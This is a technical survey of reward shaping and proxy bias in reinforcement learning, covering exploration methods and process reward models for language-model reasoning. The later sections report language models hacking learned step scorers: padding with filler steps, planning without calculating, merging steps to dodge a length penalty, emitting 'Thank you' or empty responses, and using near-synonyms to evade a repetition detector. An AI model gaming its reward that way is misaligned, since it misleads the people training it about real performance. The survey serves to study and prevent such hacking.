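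In practice, these methods do not guarantee that the final policy is free of proxy bias. Bahrpeyma found no shaping method that both chose its signal by measured true return and preserved the best policies exactly. The two aims are compatible, because the outer level could learn a changing potential instead of a weight. Mistakes at the outer level could still slow learning, but with a potential of the kind Devlin and Kudenko studied, they would not change which policy is best.

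## A simulated driver and separate explorers: keeping the proxy out of the final policy's reward

BiPaRS and BARFI have to learn how much to rely on the proxy because they use it to train the final policy. A designer can instead train two learners. One follows the proxy to gather knowledge or experience, and the other trains only on the true reward and becomes the final policy. Errors in the proxy then can't make a bad policy optimal for the second learner, but the proxy can still affect what that learner learns from.

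### A driver that inherits its teacher's world model

In *Driving Beyond Privilege*, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) trained cars in the CARLA driving simulator to follow a lane and to overtake a slower car. The true reward is 1 at the end of a successful episode and 0 otherwise. The proxy uses simulator data that the agent doesn't observe, such as the car's exact distance from the lane centre. For lane following, it penalizes drifting, stalling and collisions, and rewards speed and progress. For overtaking, it also adds 200 the first time the agent passes the other car and subtracts 500 for each collision.

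All the agents see the same kind of top-down image and use an algorithm modelled on DreamerV3, which learns a world model. This is a neural network that compresses each image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how that state will change after each action and what reward will follow. The policy then practises on imagined drives of 15 steps inside the model. Training goes as follows:

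1. A teacher learns a world model and a policy from the proxy reward alone. The researchers then freeze it.
2. A student with random initial parameters drives in the simulator, and both world models process its drives.
3. The student's world model learns to reconstruct the images and predict the true reward. It also incurs a penalty when its latent states, or its predictions of how they will change, differ from the teacher's.
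4. The student's policy practises inside the student's own world model, on predictions of the true reward.

The student never copies the teacher's actions or value estimates. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs. HER (hindsight experience replay) relabels failures as successes at other goals.

| Training | Lane following, training routes | Lane following, new routes | Overtaking, training routes | Overtaking, new routes |
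| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proxy only (the teacher) | 69.5 | 40.3 | 95.3 | 0.2 |
| True reward only | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| True reward with HER | 66.3 | 45.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| True reward with the teacher's world model | 92.5 | 49.5 | 93.2 | 6.2 |
| True reward with both | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The student clearly beat its teacher at lane following. Their success rates on the training routes for overtaking look similar, but the measure apparently counts some episodes in which the car reached the goal without overtaking. The teacher completed the manoeuvre in 71% of episodes and the student in 93%. On new routes, Khanzada and Kwon report a 27-fold improvement in success, from 0.23% to 6.17%, but the student still had about 27 collisions per kilometre.

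These results don't show how much the proxy helped the student. The student benefited from the teacher's training run as well as its own, and the experiments include no teacher that learned its world model another way, such as by exploring for novelty. It is also unclear how the student found its first successes. Until it had some, its world model could only learn to predict a true reward of zero, so no imagined drive would score higher than another.

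The proxy could still bias the student through the world model. The teacher's latent states have to predict the proxy reward, so they may represent lane position in detail and other useful facts poorly. The teacher's predictions are also likely to be least accurate in situations that the proxy taught it to avoid. The student is penalised just as strongly for disagreeing with the teacher in those situations, so its policy may train in an imagined world that is inaccurate there. The student's own images and rewards help correct these errors, and its success rates show no sign of serious harm.

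### Explorers that share their experience

A learner that follows a proxy can also pass on its raw experience. Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, trained an exploration policy on a novelty bonus alone and a task policy on the true reward alone. Both learn from one replay buffer, a store of past experience. The bonus is 1/√N, where N counts earlier visits to similar states and actions. To choose an action, the agent multiplies the two policies' probabilities:

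b(a|s) ∝ π_task(a|s) · π_explore(a|s).

Suppose the task policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the exploration policy gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.08 and 0.18, which normalize to 31% and 69%, so the agent takes the second action 69% of the time. It favours novelty, but mostly among actions that still have a reasonable probability under the task policy.

Whitney and colleagues tested this on four simulated control tasks, each in its original version and in a version with sparse rewards. They used soft actor-critic, a common algorithm that also rewards the policy for randomness. With the separate explorer, soft actor-critic did about as well as without any bonus, or better, in all eight cases. When they added the bonus to the reward instead, it did worse than with no bonus in four of them. They also tried keeping separate value estimates for the two rewards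 while training one policy on the sum. This never beat simply adding the bonus to the reward, so the benefit came from separating the policies.

In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2021) kept the true reward r in the explorer's objective, r + λh, where h is a novelty bonus. The final policy learns from the explorer's data using r alone. In a 10-by-10 grid with a goal in the far corner, two of their three versions came close to the best possible return at almost every λ from 0.01 to 100, so λ would have needed little tuning for that task. In some harder tasks, the final policy reached high returns with up to 40% fewer episodes than the best agents trained directly on r + λh.

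### A scheduler for several proxies

Three years earlier, Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning by Playing*, had trained a robot arm with a set of proxies that rewarded simple events such as touching a block, moving it, or bringing it close to another. Each reward, including the true one, had its own policy, which learned from all the data using that reward.

A scheduler decides which policy acts. In simulation it chose twice per episode, once every 180 steps. For each possible choice, it averages the true return that followed over the last 50 episodes, and it then picks policy i with probability proportional to

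exp(Rᵢ/η),

where Rᵢ is that average and η controls how strongly the scheduler favours the best policy. Before the first success, every average is zero, so the scheduler picks at random and the arm keeps practising all the skills.

A policy rewarded for lifting a block may hold it in the air indefinitely, as in Popov and colleagues' brick-stacking task. Here this does no harm, because the stacking policy earns nothing for holding the block. If the scheduler switches to the stacking policy while the block is in the air, the arm can practise stacking from a useful position.

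On a simulated stacking task, the arm learned reliably both with this learned scheduler and with one that chose at random. It learned more slowly and less reliably when only the true-reward policy acted, even though the other policies still learned. On a harder task, putting two blocks into a box with a lid, the arm succeeded with the learned scheduler but learned to put in only one block with the random one. A physical arm learned to lift a block in about 10 hours and then succeeded in all of roughly 50 trials. *What, not how* (2020) later applied the method to an insertion task.

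### Learning from another policy's data

A final policy that trains on the true reward can still fail because another policy chose most of the actions in its data. In the 14-by-14 version of Schäfer and colleagues' grid, an agent trained on the blend averaged a return of 0.94 over training, while the version with a separate final policy, using the same algorithm and bonus, averaged 0.65. In another environment, a corridor, the agent had to stop at a goal and stay there, while the novelty bonus rewarded it for moving on. Final policies trained with Q-learning averaged about zero or less in all six versions of that task.

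Schäfer and colleagues blame distribution shift, meaning that the final policy would visit different situations and take different actions from those in the data it learns from. Some of their algorithms correct for this by weighting actions by probability ratios, as EIPO does. If the final policy would take an action 90% of the time and the explorer only 1%, each instance of that action in the data counts 90 times, so a single lucky or unlucky outcome can dominate an update. Some of the sudden drops in return coincided with unstable weights.

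They reduced the problem by penalizing differences between the two policies. If the penalty applies only to the explorer, as in the decoupled baseline in the Atari study, the final policy's objective stays free of the proxy. But they also tried applying it to the final policy, which pulls that policy towards the explorer's behaviour and so brings the proxy indirectly into its objective.

Q-learning doesn't need those weights, but it tends to overestimate actions that the explorer never tried. Each update uses the highest estimate in the next state, which is often too high. Suppose that in every state the network rates some untried action 0.1 above the tried ones, although all are equally good. At γ = 0.99, each update passes most of the existing error back and adds nearly another 0.1, until the estimates are about 10 too high. An agent that collected its own data could correct this error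 by trying the overrated action, but a learner that has only the explorer's data can't.

### Retraining after exploration

*Offline Retraining for Online RL* (Mark, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) deals with overestimation by training the final policy from scratch after exploration. The explorer trains on the true reward plus a novelty bonus. The final policy learns from all the stored data, using the true reward and a pessimistic algorithm that avoids relying on actions the data don't cover.

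In their illustration, an agent starts with demonstrations of a long route over a wall, although a shorter route goes under it. Without a bonus, the agent keeps to the long route. With a large bonus, it explores so widely that the best policy for the blended reward isn't directed at reaching the goal. The data the agent collects include trips under the wall, though none follows the shortest path. The retrained policy combines the useful parts of those trips and takes the shortest path.

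On six simulated manipulation tasks, adding the bonus and retraining raised the average score from 66.7 to 84.3 with one base algorithm and from 65.6 to 75.0 with another, although two of the six scores fell with the latter. The effect of retraining itself is clearer on two tasks with simulated running robots and sparse rewards:

| Training | Average success rate |
| --- | --- |
| True reward only | 0% |
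| True reward plus bonus | 27.5% |
| Retraining on the true reward after exploring with the bonus | 73% |

Retraining from scratch can itself help a neural network, because networks often overfit to early data. To control for this, Mark and colleagues also retrained a policy from scratch with the bonus still in its reward. It did much worse than the policy retrained without the bonus, which is good evidence that removing the bonus mattered. On the two tasks where they measured the bonus, it never fell to zero. On one it rose during training, so waiting for it to fade would not have worked.

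Pessimism was essential on those two tasks. When Mark and colleagues retrained on the same data with an ordinary algorithm, the value estimates exploded and the policy was useless.

### A ferry that the explorer never finds

Neither a clean reward nor a pessimistic algorithm can supply experience that the explorer never collected. In the earlier five-step road example, with γ = 0.9, riding straight ahead is worth 0.656. If a ferry two steps behind the rider goes straight to the goal and arrives on the third step, taking it is worth 0.9² = 0.81.

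The proxy gives 1 for each step closer and −1 for each step away. An explorer that follows it rides straight ahead but steps back at random 1% of the time, so it steps back twice at the start in about one episode in 10,000. After 1,000 episodes, there is roughly a 90% chance that the data contain no ferry ride.

A final policy that learns from these data using only the true reward will ride straight ahead. The proxy lowers its true return by 0.154, even though it never enters the policy's reward. Optimism about untried actions wouldn't necessarily help, because in a larger world the data wouldn't distinguish the road to the ferry from the many roads that lead nowhere.

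With a fixed blend, proxy bias can persist however long the agent trains. Here more exploration would eventually remove it, but that can take impractically long. If the ferry were six steps back, the explorer would take about a trillion episodes to find it. A single ride might not be enough, since a pessimistic algorithm can assign a low value to a route that appears only once in its data. On their hardest tasks, Mark and colleagues partly addressed this by having the retrained policy learn from rewarded steps more often.

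An explorer that seeks novelty instead of progress would probably find the ferry sooner, but it can be slow to find a small goal nearby. Whitney and colleagues built a corridor with a very small goal close to the start. Their explorer covered the corridor quickly but found the goal later than an agent that moved more randomly.

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar and Patil, 2026) gives more direct evidence that discouraging exploration can change the final policy without changing which policy is best. Malegaonkar and Patil added a small penalty for exploratory actions that the best policy could avoid, and their agents got stuck in poor states. Adding either of two exploration bonuses fixed this.

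Griesbach and D'Eramo (2025), in *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization*, avoid a hand-designed proxy by sending the explorer wherever the final policy's value estimates are most wrong. The explorer's reward is

|r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)|,

where Q is the final policy's estimate. If the explorer maximized the sum of these errors, it might avoid the goal so that it could keep collecting small ones, much as the rider on the five-step road shuttled one step short. It therefore seeks the largest single error, discounted by how far away it is. To limit distribution shift, each policy proposes an action at every step, and the agent tends to pick the one with more to gain over the alternative. Griesbach and D'Eramo report robust results with soft actor-critic under dense rewards, sparse rewards and rewards that penalize movement, without retuning.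 They didn't compare it with other exploration methods. *KEA* (2025) also coordinates two sources of exploration, because a novelty bonus and soft actor-critic's own randomness can interfere with each other.

### Using the proxy only to direct exploration

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, worked out how much a proxy can speed up learning if it only directs exploration. The proxy here is a potential Φ that estimates V*, the value of each state under the best policy. They assume that

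V*(s) ≤ βΦ(s)

for every state and some known β ≥ 1. Φ may be too low, but by no more than a factor of β.

Their algorithm, UCBVI-Shaped, builds a model of the environment by counting what followed each action, then plans with that model. It adds a bonus for rarely tried actions that is roughly proportional to βΦ/√N, so it explores less in states where the proxy is low. It also caps every state's estimated value at βΦ(s). Since V* is never above the cap, the cap can't make the best route look worse than it is.

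The cap lets the agent rule out whole regions. Suppose an action's value, calculated with the cap on the next state, is at least Δ below the best action's value. The agent stops choosing that action after about (βΦ_max/Δ)² tries, ignoring constants and logarithms, where Φ_max is the largest value of Φ. It then also stops visiting states it can reach only through such actions.

Let S′ be the set of states that remain, A the set of actions, and L the number of steps in an episode. The total true return lost over T episodes is then at most on the order of

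LβΦ_max √(|S′| · |A| · T),

plus terms that grow only logarithmically with T. Dividing by T gives the average loss per episode. To bring that down to ε, the agent needs on the order of

(LβΦ_max)² · |S′| · |A| / ε²

episodes, again ignoring logarithms. The corresponding bound without a proxy has all the states in place of S′ and L in place of βΦ_max. If the proxy rules out half of a maze, it therefore halves the main term in the number of episodes. The average loss still shrinks to zero as T grows, so no proxy bias remains in the long run.

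In simulated mazes, the proxy helped most when the agent started between two corridors and only one led to the goal. It helped less in a single corridor, where there was little to rule out. These tests couldn't reveal bias from a misleading proxy, because Gupta, Zhai and colleagues made the proxy Φ by multiplying V* by random factors within the range β allowed.

The ferry example shows what can happen when the assumption fails. Here Φ is the value of riding straight to the goal from each position, and the same cap applies with discounting. The ferry landing is seven steps from the goal by road, so Φ there is 0.9⁶ = 0.531, while the true value is 1. The assumption therefore holds only if β is at least 1.88. With β = 1, the cap one step behind the start is 0.9⁵ = 0.590, so stepping back looks worth at most 0.9 × 0.590 = 0.531, while riding ahead is worth 0.656. The agent soon stops stepping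 back, possibly before it has ever seen the ferry.

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues also tested a version that chooses β during training by comparing the returns from several candidate values. It did about as well as the version with a known β, except when β was large. It could find the ferry if one candidate were large enough and the algorithm kept trying that value until the agent reached the landing.

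## Mathematical reasoning in language models: step scores and final answers

A language model usually solves a mathematics problem by writing out its reasoning in steps and then stating an answer. A checker compares the answer with the correct one and gives an outcome reward of 1 or 0. This is the true reward, and it arrives only once per solution. For a denser signal, researchers train a second model, called a process reward model, to score each step. As *VeriGate* (2026) explains, the outcome reward is hard to hack if the checker is trustworthy, but it doesn't show which steps helped. The process reward model provides that information, but its scores can be biased and open to hacking because it is learned.

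The step scorer learns from labelled steps, which people judged one by one in PRM800K, a widely used dataset. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used automatic labels instead. A model finished each partial solution eight times, and the latest step counted as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. A pointless step passes this test easily, because it doesn't stop the model from reaching the right answer.

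### How padding can beat a correct answer

Gao and colleagues trained models with PPO on

5 · (1 if the answer is correct) + the sum of the step scores,

with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In one of their examples, the scorer gave the first five steps 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93. Much later steps, which consisted of a single word or an emoji, still earned between 0.12 and 0.20.

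A solution with those five opening steps and a correct answer earns 4.78 + 5 = 9.78. A solution with the same opening, 34 filler steps worth 0.15 each and a wrong answer earns 4.78 + 5.10 = 9.88. The wrong solution earns more, and adding more filler would increase the difference.

A correct solution with the same filler would earn even more, so the model still has an incentive to answer correctly, but that incentive is small relative to the total return. In Gao and colleagues' example, the return was 146.42, and a correct answer could contribute at most 5. A model that pads until it reaches its length limit also never states an answer.

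The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. "Greedy" means the model always picks the most likely next token, and "sampled" means it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Training signal | Greedy | Sampled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Outcome reward only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
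| Plus a learned score for the whole solution | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| Plus step scores, after one pass through the data | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Plus normalized step scores, after five passes | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| Plus clipped step scores | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Plus differenced step scores | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Plus clipped and differenced step scores | 31.44 | 28.20 |

The learned score for the whole solution made no difference, probably because the checker already supplied the same information more accurately. Training with raw step scores greatly reduced the model's greedy accuracy. Normalizing the scores only delayed the decline, with greedy accuracy falling from 29.66 after two passes to 12.36 after five.

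### Clipping and differencing

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. Clipping replaces each step's score p with

min(p − η, 0),

where η is a threshold. Good steps earn nothing and poor steps earn a penalty, so extra steps can't raise the total.

Differencing gives step k its own score minus the score of the next step, pₖ − pₖ₊₁. The last step gets no score, and the one before it keeps its full score. When the rewards from step k onwards are added up, everything cancels except pₖ. The return from that step is therefore

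pₖ + 5 · (1 if the answer is correct),

however many steps follow.

This is the telescoping sum from potential-based shaping, with −pₖ as a potential that depends on the action. Differencing doesn't correct for the leftover pₖ, which can change which policy is best. A step that scores 0.9 and leads to a correct answer 50% of the time has an expected return of 3.4. One that scores 0.4 and succeeds 55% of the time has an expected return of 3.15, so training favours the worse step.

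Differencing also leaves a small incentive to add filler steps. A model that is sure of its answer gets a return of 5 for stating it immediately and 5.15 for adding a filler step first. Clipping the scores before differencing removes this incentive if η is above 0.15, because the filler step then receives a penalty.

Gao and colleagues tested the combination on six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. It raised sampled accuracy on MATH by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points over the outcome reward alone. Greedy accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +0.9 points, which is small enough to be noise. The repairs prevented the collapse, but the repaired step scores added little to what the models learned from the outcome reward.

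### Valuing a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that the fault lies in adding up the scores. When researchers use a process reward model to choose between finished solutions, they usually rate each one by its lowest-scoring step, since one error can ruin a proof. Their method, PURE, trains on the same quantity:

maximize E[min(p₁, …, pₙ)].

Each step up to and including the worst one receives the worst score as its return. Later steps receive 0, because they can no longer affect the minimum. Suppose the third of four steps is wrong:

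| Step | Score | Return when summing | Return under PURE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| 3 (wrong) | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

When step scores are summed, even the wrong step has a positive return. PURE uses the minimum step score instead, so adding a filler step can only lower the return or leave it unchanged.

To use this with existing training code, PURE multiplies each score by a weight,

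exp(−pᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−pⱼ/T),

and then sums as usual. At a low temperature T, nearly all the weight falls on the worst step. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues used T = 0.1.

They trained a step scorer on PRM800K and then trained three models on about 8,000 MATH problems. The first model used step scores alone, the second used checked answers alone, and the third used step scores on every problem plus checked answers on a randomly chosen tenth of them, about 800. The third model rarely observed the true reward, as in the random form of semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The table gives each model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

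| Model | Before training | Step scores only | Checked answers only | Step scores, a tenth checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

(The paper prints 49.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with step scores only, but the five accuracies average 48.3.)

The combination performed best for all three models, although it used a tenth as many answers as the second version. The five-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is less reliable than it looks because almost all of it comes from AMC23, a set of 40 problems on which accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four benchmarks, the combination beat checked answers alone by only 0.6 points, compared with about 3.4 points for the other two models. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues also report scores for the best saved version of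 each model, which favours lucky results.

The differences in stability are clearer. With summed scores, training collapsed at training step 25, whether or not it included checked answers. By training step 80, average accuracy was about 30%, below the original model's 39.5%. With PURE, training remained stable for more than 200 training steps, and models that used step scores matched the MATH accuracy of models trained on checked answers alone in about 30% as many training steps.

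### What the models learned to exploit

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues describe three kinds of reward hacking:

- With summed scores, the model wrote plans for solving the problem and never did the calculation. The scorer rated planning steps more highly than attempted solutions.
- With a baseline that penalized responses for having more steps, the model put its whole solution into one enormous step. The code separated steps at blank lines, so the model stopped writing blank lines.
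- With step scores alone, the model eventually wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The scorer reads from left to right and can't tell that no solution will follow, so it gave these responses high scores.

The third kind occurred in every run that used PURE with step scores alone. In one run, step scores rose sharply at about training step 270 while the share of correct answers fell. Taking the minimum of the step scores probably adds to the incentive to write fewer steps. If each step has an independent 10% chance of a low score, a ten-step solution avoids low scores 35% of the time, while a one-step response such as "Thank you" does so 90% of the time.

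Checking a tenth of the problems prevented this in the reported run. An empty response to a checked problem receives less reward than a correct one. The model is given no indication of which problems have answers on file, so what it learns from the checked ones carries over to the rest. Occasional inspections work the same way for the cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

The protection failed when Cheng, Qiao and colleagues doubled the weight on step scores for Qwen2.5-7B, and training collapsed at step 365. Just before the collapse, the checker had accepted the final answers of some long, repetitive responses, and the model learned to repeat itself within five updates. Giving repetitive responses no reward hardly helped, because the model switched to near-synonyms that the repetition detector missed.

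### Updating the scorer during training

PURE's scorer never changes, so the model can keep exploiting any weakness it finds. PRIME, introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), keeps training the scorer on the model's latest solutions. This training requires checked answers but no labelled steps.

PRIME relies on a result from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). Take two copies of a language model, freeze one as π_ref, and train the other, π_φ, so that

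R(y) = β log [π_φ(y) / π_ref(y)]

predicts whether response y is correct. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm splits into one term per token:

hₜ = β log [π_φ(yₜ | earlier text) / π_ref(yₜ | earlier text)].

If β = 0.1 and a token has probability 0.4 under π_φ and 0.2 under π_ref, its reward is 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07. The scorer thus learns a reward for every token without any labelled steps. In that paper's tests, adding automatically generated step labels did not improve results further.

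*AgentRM* (2025), which uses the same formula for agents, writes the reward as qₜ − qₜ₋₁, the change in the estimated outcome of the episode. These changes also telescope, so a response's total is the scorer's estimate for the finished response. Filler therefore increases the total only if it raises that estimate. But as with Chu's extra score, the finished response's value doesn't cancel, so a scorer that scores some style of writing too highly can still change which response gets the highest reward.

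PRIME counters this by updating the scorer on every batch:

1. The model writes several solutions to each question, and the checker marks the answers.
2. The scorer trains on those marks, then gives each token a reward.
3. For both rewards, the algorithm compares each solution with the others for the same question.
4. The model trains on the sum of the two resulting advantages.

If the model starts producing text that the scorer rates too highly, the checker marks those answers wrong and the scorer learns to give such text lower scores. This requires a steady supply of checked answers, whereas PURE used them for only a tenth of its training problems.

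Cui and colleagues report that PRIME, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, produced a model that averaged 48.9% on the same five benchmarks, compared with 32.2% after supervised training alone. They also report in their abstract that the model beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the developer's tuned version, on seven reasoning benchmarks with 10% of the training data.

The 16.7-point gain includes the effect of training on checked answers as well as the effect of the token rewards. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues trained the same base model on checked answers alone and reached 48.3%, almost the same result. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different data and starting points, but it suggests that the token rewards account for only a small part of the gain.

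Later papers question how well these implicit rewards judge individual steps. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis suggesting that implicit rewards fit the training data as well as explicit step scores but often generalize poorly. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) keeps the efficient online updates but tries to make the scores reflect the individual steps more accurately.

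Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, argue that PRIME's formula holds only under strict assumptions about the reward and the model. They instead train a scorer to tell expert solutions from the model's own. To limit reward hacking, when training the scorer, they use the average token reward instead of the sum. They report better results than earlier process-reward methods on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, using models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. Averaging doesn't fully prevent hacking, however, since in Gao and colleagues' tests, dividing the step scores by the number of steps still favoured a solution that repeated its last sentence often enough.

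### Counting step scores only when the answer is right

A simpler defence is a gate. Step scores count if the final answer is correct and are worth nothing otherwise. *ReCode* (2025), first released as *Posterior-GRPO*, uses a gate for programming. Its reward has one term for correct formatting, one for passing all the tests, and a score for the quality of the reasoning that applies only if the program passes. Leaving formatting aside, the reward is

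r · (1 + h),

where r is 1 for a program that passes and 0 for one that fails. Every passing program then beats every failing one, however well the failing program's reasoning scores.

*H²R* (2026) found that without a gate, 34.2% of wrong responses to mathematics problems received high process scores. When a question states the claim to be proved, a model can write invalid steps and then copy the claim as its conclusion. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 41.3% accuracy after training with the gate, compared with about 30% before training, even though only the untrained model received hints.

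*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which a model earned points for good reasoning habits whether or not its answers were correct. By step 1,302, total reward was still rising while accuracy was falling. The paper concludes that changing the weights would only move the problem elsewhere, and recommends a gate. In theory, a small enough weight on a bounded proxy also works, as the bound for fixed blends shows.

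A gated score can also help GRPO favour better-reasoned responses when every response to a prompt is correct, in which case the outcome reward alone gives no signal.

However, gating doesn't remove proxy bias. Suppose one method solves a problem 60% of the time with a reasoning score of 0.9, while another solves it 90% of the time with a score of 0.2. Their average rewards are 0.6 × 1.9 = 1.14 and 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so training favours the less reliable method. If h ranges from 0 to λ, the policy π that is best under the gated reward satisfies

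J(π) ≥ J* / (1 + λ),

where J* is the highest possible success rate. With λ = 1, the model could give up as much as half of its success rate.

The weights in *StructReward* (2026), a method for problems that combine text and images, allow a larger loss. Apart from 0.10 for formatting, its reward for a correct answer is

0.25 + 0.75 · (match with reference steps) · (1 + 0.15 · consistency).

If both scores range from 0 to 1, a correct answer gets a reward between 0.25 and 1.11. A model that follows the reference steps perfectly but is right only 30% of the time averages 0.33, while a model that is always right but uses its own method averages 0.25. The gate gives wrong answers no reward for their steps, but a model can still get a higher average reward by imitating the reference than by answering correctly more often.

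A gate also removes the proxy's influence where the true reward is sparsest. If all of a model's solutions are wrong, the gate sets all of their step scores to zero, and the model learns nothing from them.

A gate relies on its checker being accurate. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained models with GRPO against a checker that made mistakes. In one setting, the share of answers that the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were actually correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed the same pattern after only 320 sampled responses each. In such a case, the "true" reward is itself a proxy, and a gate would give step scores to the wrong answers that the checker accepts.

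### Using step scores to find new solutions

Unlike a gate, reward-swap policy optimization, the method in *RSPO*, also uses step scores from failed attempts, but only to direct exploration. Its tests use agents that shop online or do household tasks, not mathematics, but the conflict between the two rewards is the same. Each round goes as follows:

1. Copy the current policy and train the copy on step scores alone for three updates.
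2. Let the copy attempt tasks, then replace its step scores with the outcome reward.
3. Train the original policy for three updates on outcome rewards alone, with seven-eighths of the data from its own attempts and one-eighth from the copy's most successful ones.
4. Discard the copy and its data.

The final policy's objective is

(7/8) · J_own + (1/8) · J_copy,

where both terms use the outcome reward. The step scorer is a 3-billion-parameter model trained so that its scores for an episode add up to the final result.

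On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the step scores alone led to reward hacking. The average step reward kept rising, while the success rate rose and then fell. With reward swapping, success rates improved for every algorithm tested:

| Algorithm | 1.5B, outcome only | 1.5B, with swapping | 7B, outcome only | 7B, with swapping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
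| GRPO | 65.1 | 70.6 | 68.5 | 75.0 |
| GiGPO (a variant of GRPO) | 67.4 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 77.3 |
| PPO | 57.3 | 69.3 | 70.6 | 74.0 |

These comparisons match the number of updates to the final policy but not the amount of experience. Reward swapping used about 2.3 times as many episodes, counting the copy's attempts. A control run trained the copy on outcome rewards instead of step scores and left the rest unchanged. It reached 64.1%, no better than ordinary GRPO, so the extra episodes don't seem to explain the gain. With three runs each and a spread of more than four points between runs, the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

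The method was sensitive to its settings. The benefit disappeared when the copy trained on step scores for ten updates per round instead of three. Taking a quarter of the data from the copy lowered the success rate to 54.7%, compared with 61.7% for GRPO in the same tests. Choosing the copy's episodes at random instead of by outcome gave a success rate of only 12.8%.

Adding strong noise to the step scores reduced the success rate from 66.4% to 60.9%, about the same as GRPO's. In this test, a bad proxy removed the benefit of exploring but did little further harm.

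### DeepSeek's case against process rewards

The company DeepSeek avoided learned rewards when it trained its models to reason. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model, R1-Zero, that received one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning between the required tags. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

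DeepSeek gives three reasons for not using process rewards:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- A learned step scorer inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the training process.

The researchers add that process rewards may still work, despite their own failures with them. They did use learned rewards for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

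PURE partly supports the first objection, since one of its models stopped writing blank lines, which changed what counted as a step. PRIME avoids that problem by scoring tokens, and it addresses much of the second objection by learning from checked answers instead of labelled steps.

The evidence supports DeepSeek on the third point when step scores are the only reward or when training simply adds them up. Hacking appeared in Gao and colleagues' runs, in every run of PURE with step scores alone, and on WebShop. But "inevitably" is too strong for the safer combinations. When a tenth of the answers were checked, PURE trained without hacking at its normal weights. However, those runs lasted only 500 to 1,000 steps, at most about a tenth as long as R1-Zero's, and hacking can take time to appear.

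In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude that process rewards are often better than outcome rewards for choosing among finished solutions, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes do better.

The case for process rewards is strongest when the model almost never solves the problem. DeepSeek started R1-Zero from a strong model, and its earlier attempts with smaller models produced no meaningful improvement on AIME. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) trained models to produce a particular film quotation. With a reward only for the exact quotation, a model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, but one that started at about 0.5% never did.

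Clay and colleagues found that a dense and accurate reward can teach a model behaviour that it almost never produces at first. In the quotation task, they rewarded partial matches. In the mathematics task, a language model gave partial credit for five known parts of the solution to a single AIME problem. The mathematics result shows what an accurate step scorer could achieve, but few real problems come with a reliable list of intermediate results.

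## Tool-calling language models: how normalization changes the weights

A designer who adds two rewards together chooses a weight for each, but most training code rescales the rewards before the model learns from them. This can make the effective weights very different from the written ones. GRPO, for example, samples a group of G responses to each prompt and gives response j the advantage

Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − group mean) / (group standard deviation),

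where Rⱼ is the response's total reward.

Multiplying every reward by 10 changes nothing, because the top and bottom of the fraction both grow tenfold. A reward's influence depends on how much it varies within a group compared with the other rewards. *Decomposer* (2026) notes that a highly variable reward can dominate the total even when the others have substantial weights.

Normalization changes the reward weights in tool calling, where a model reads a request and a list of available functions, then writes the function calls needed to answer the request. A common setup gives a correctness reward between −3 and 3 for matching the reference calls, and a format reward of 1 or 0 for putting each part of the output in the right place. Correctness is the true reward. Good format is a requirement as well as an easy-to-compute second signal, but the arithmetic is the same as for a proxy.

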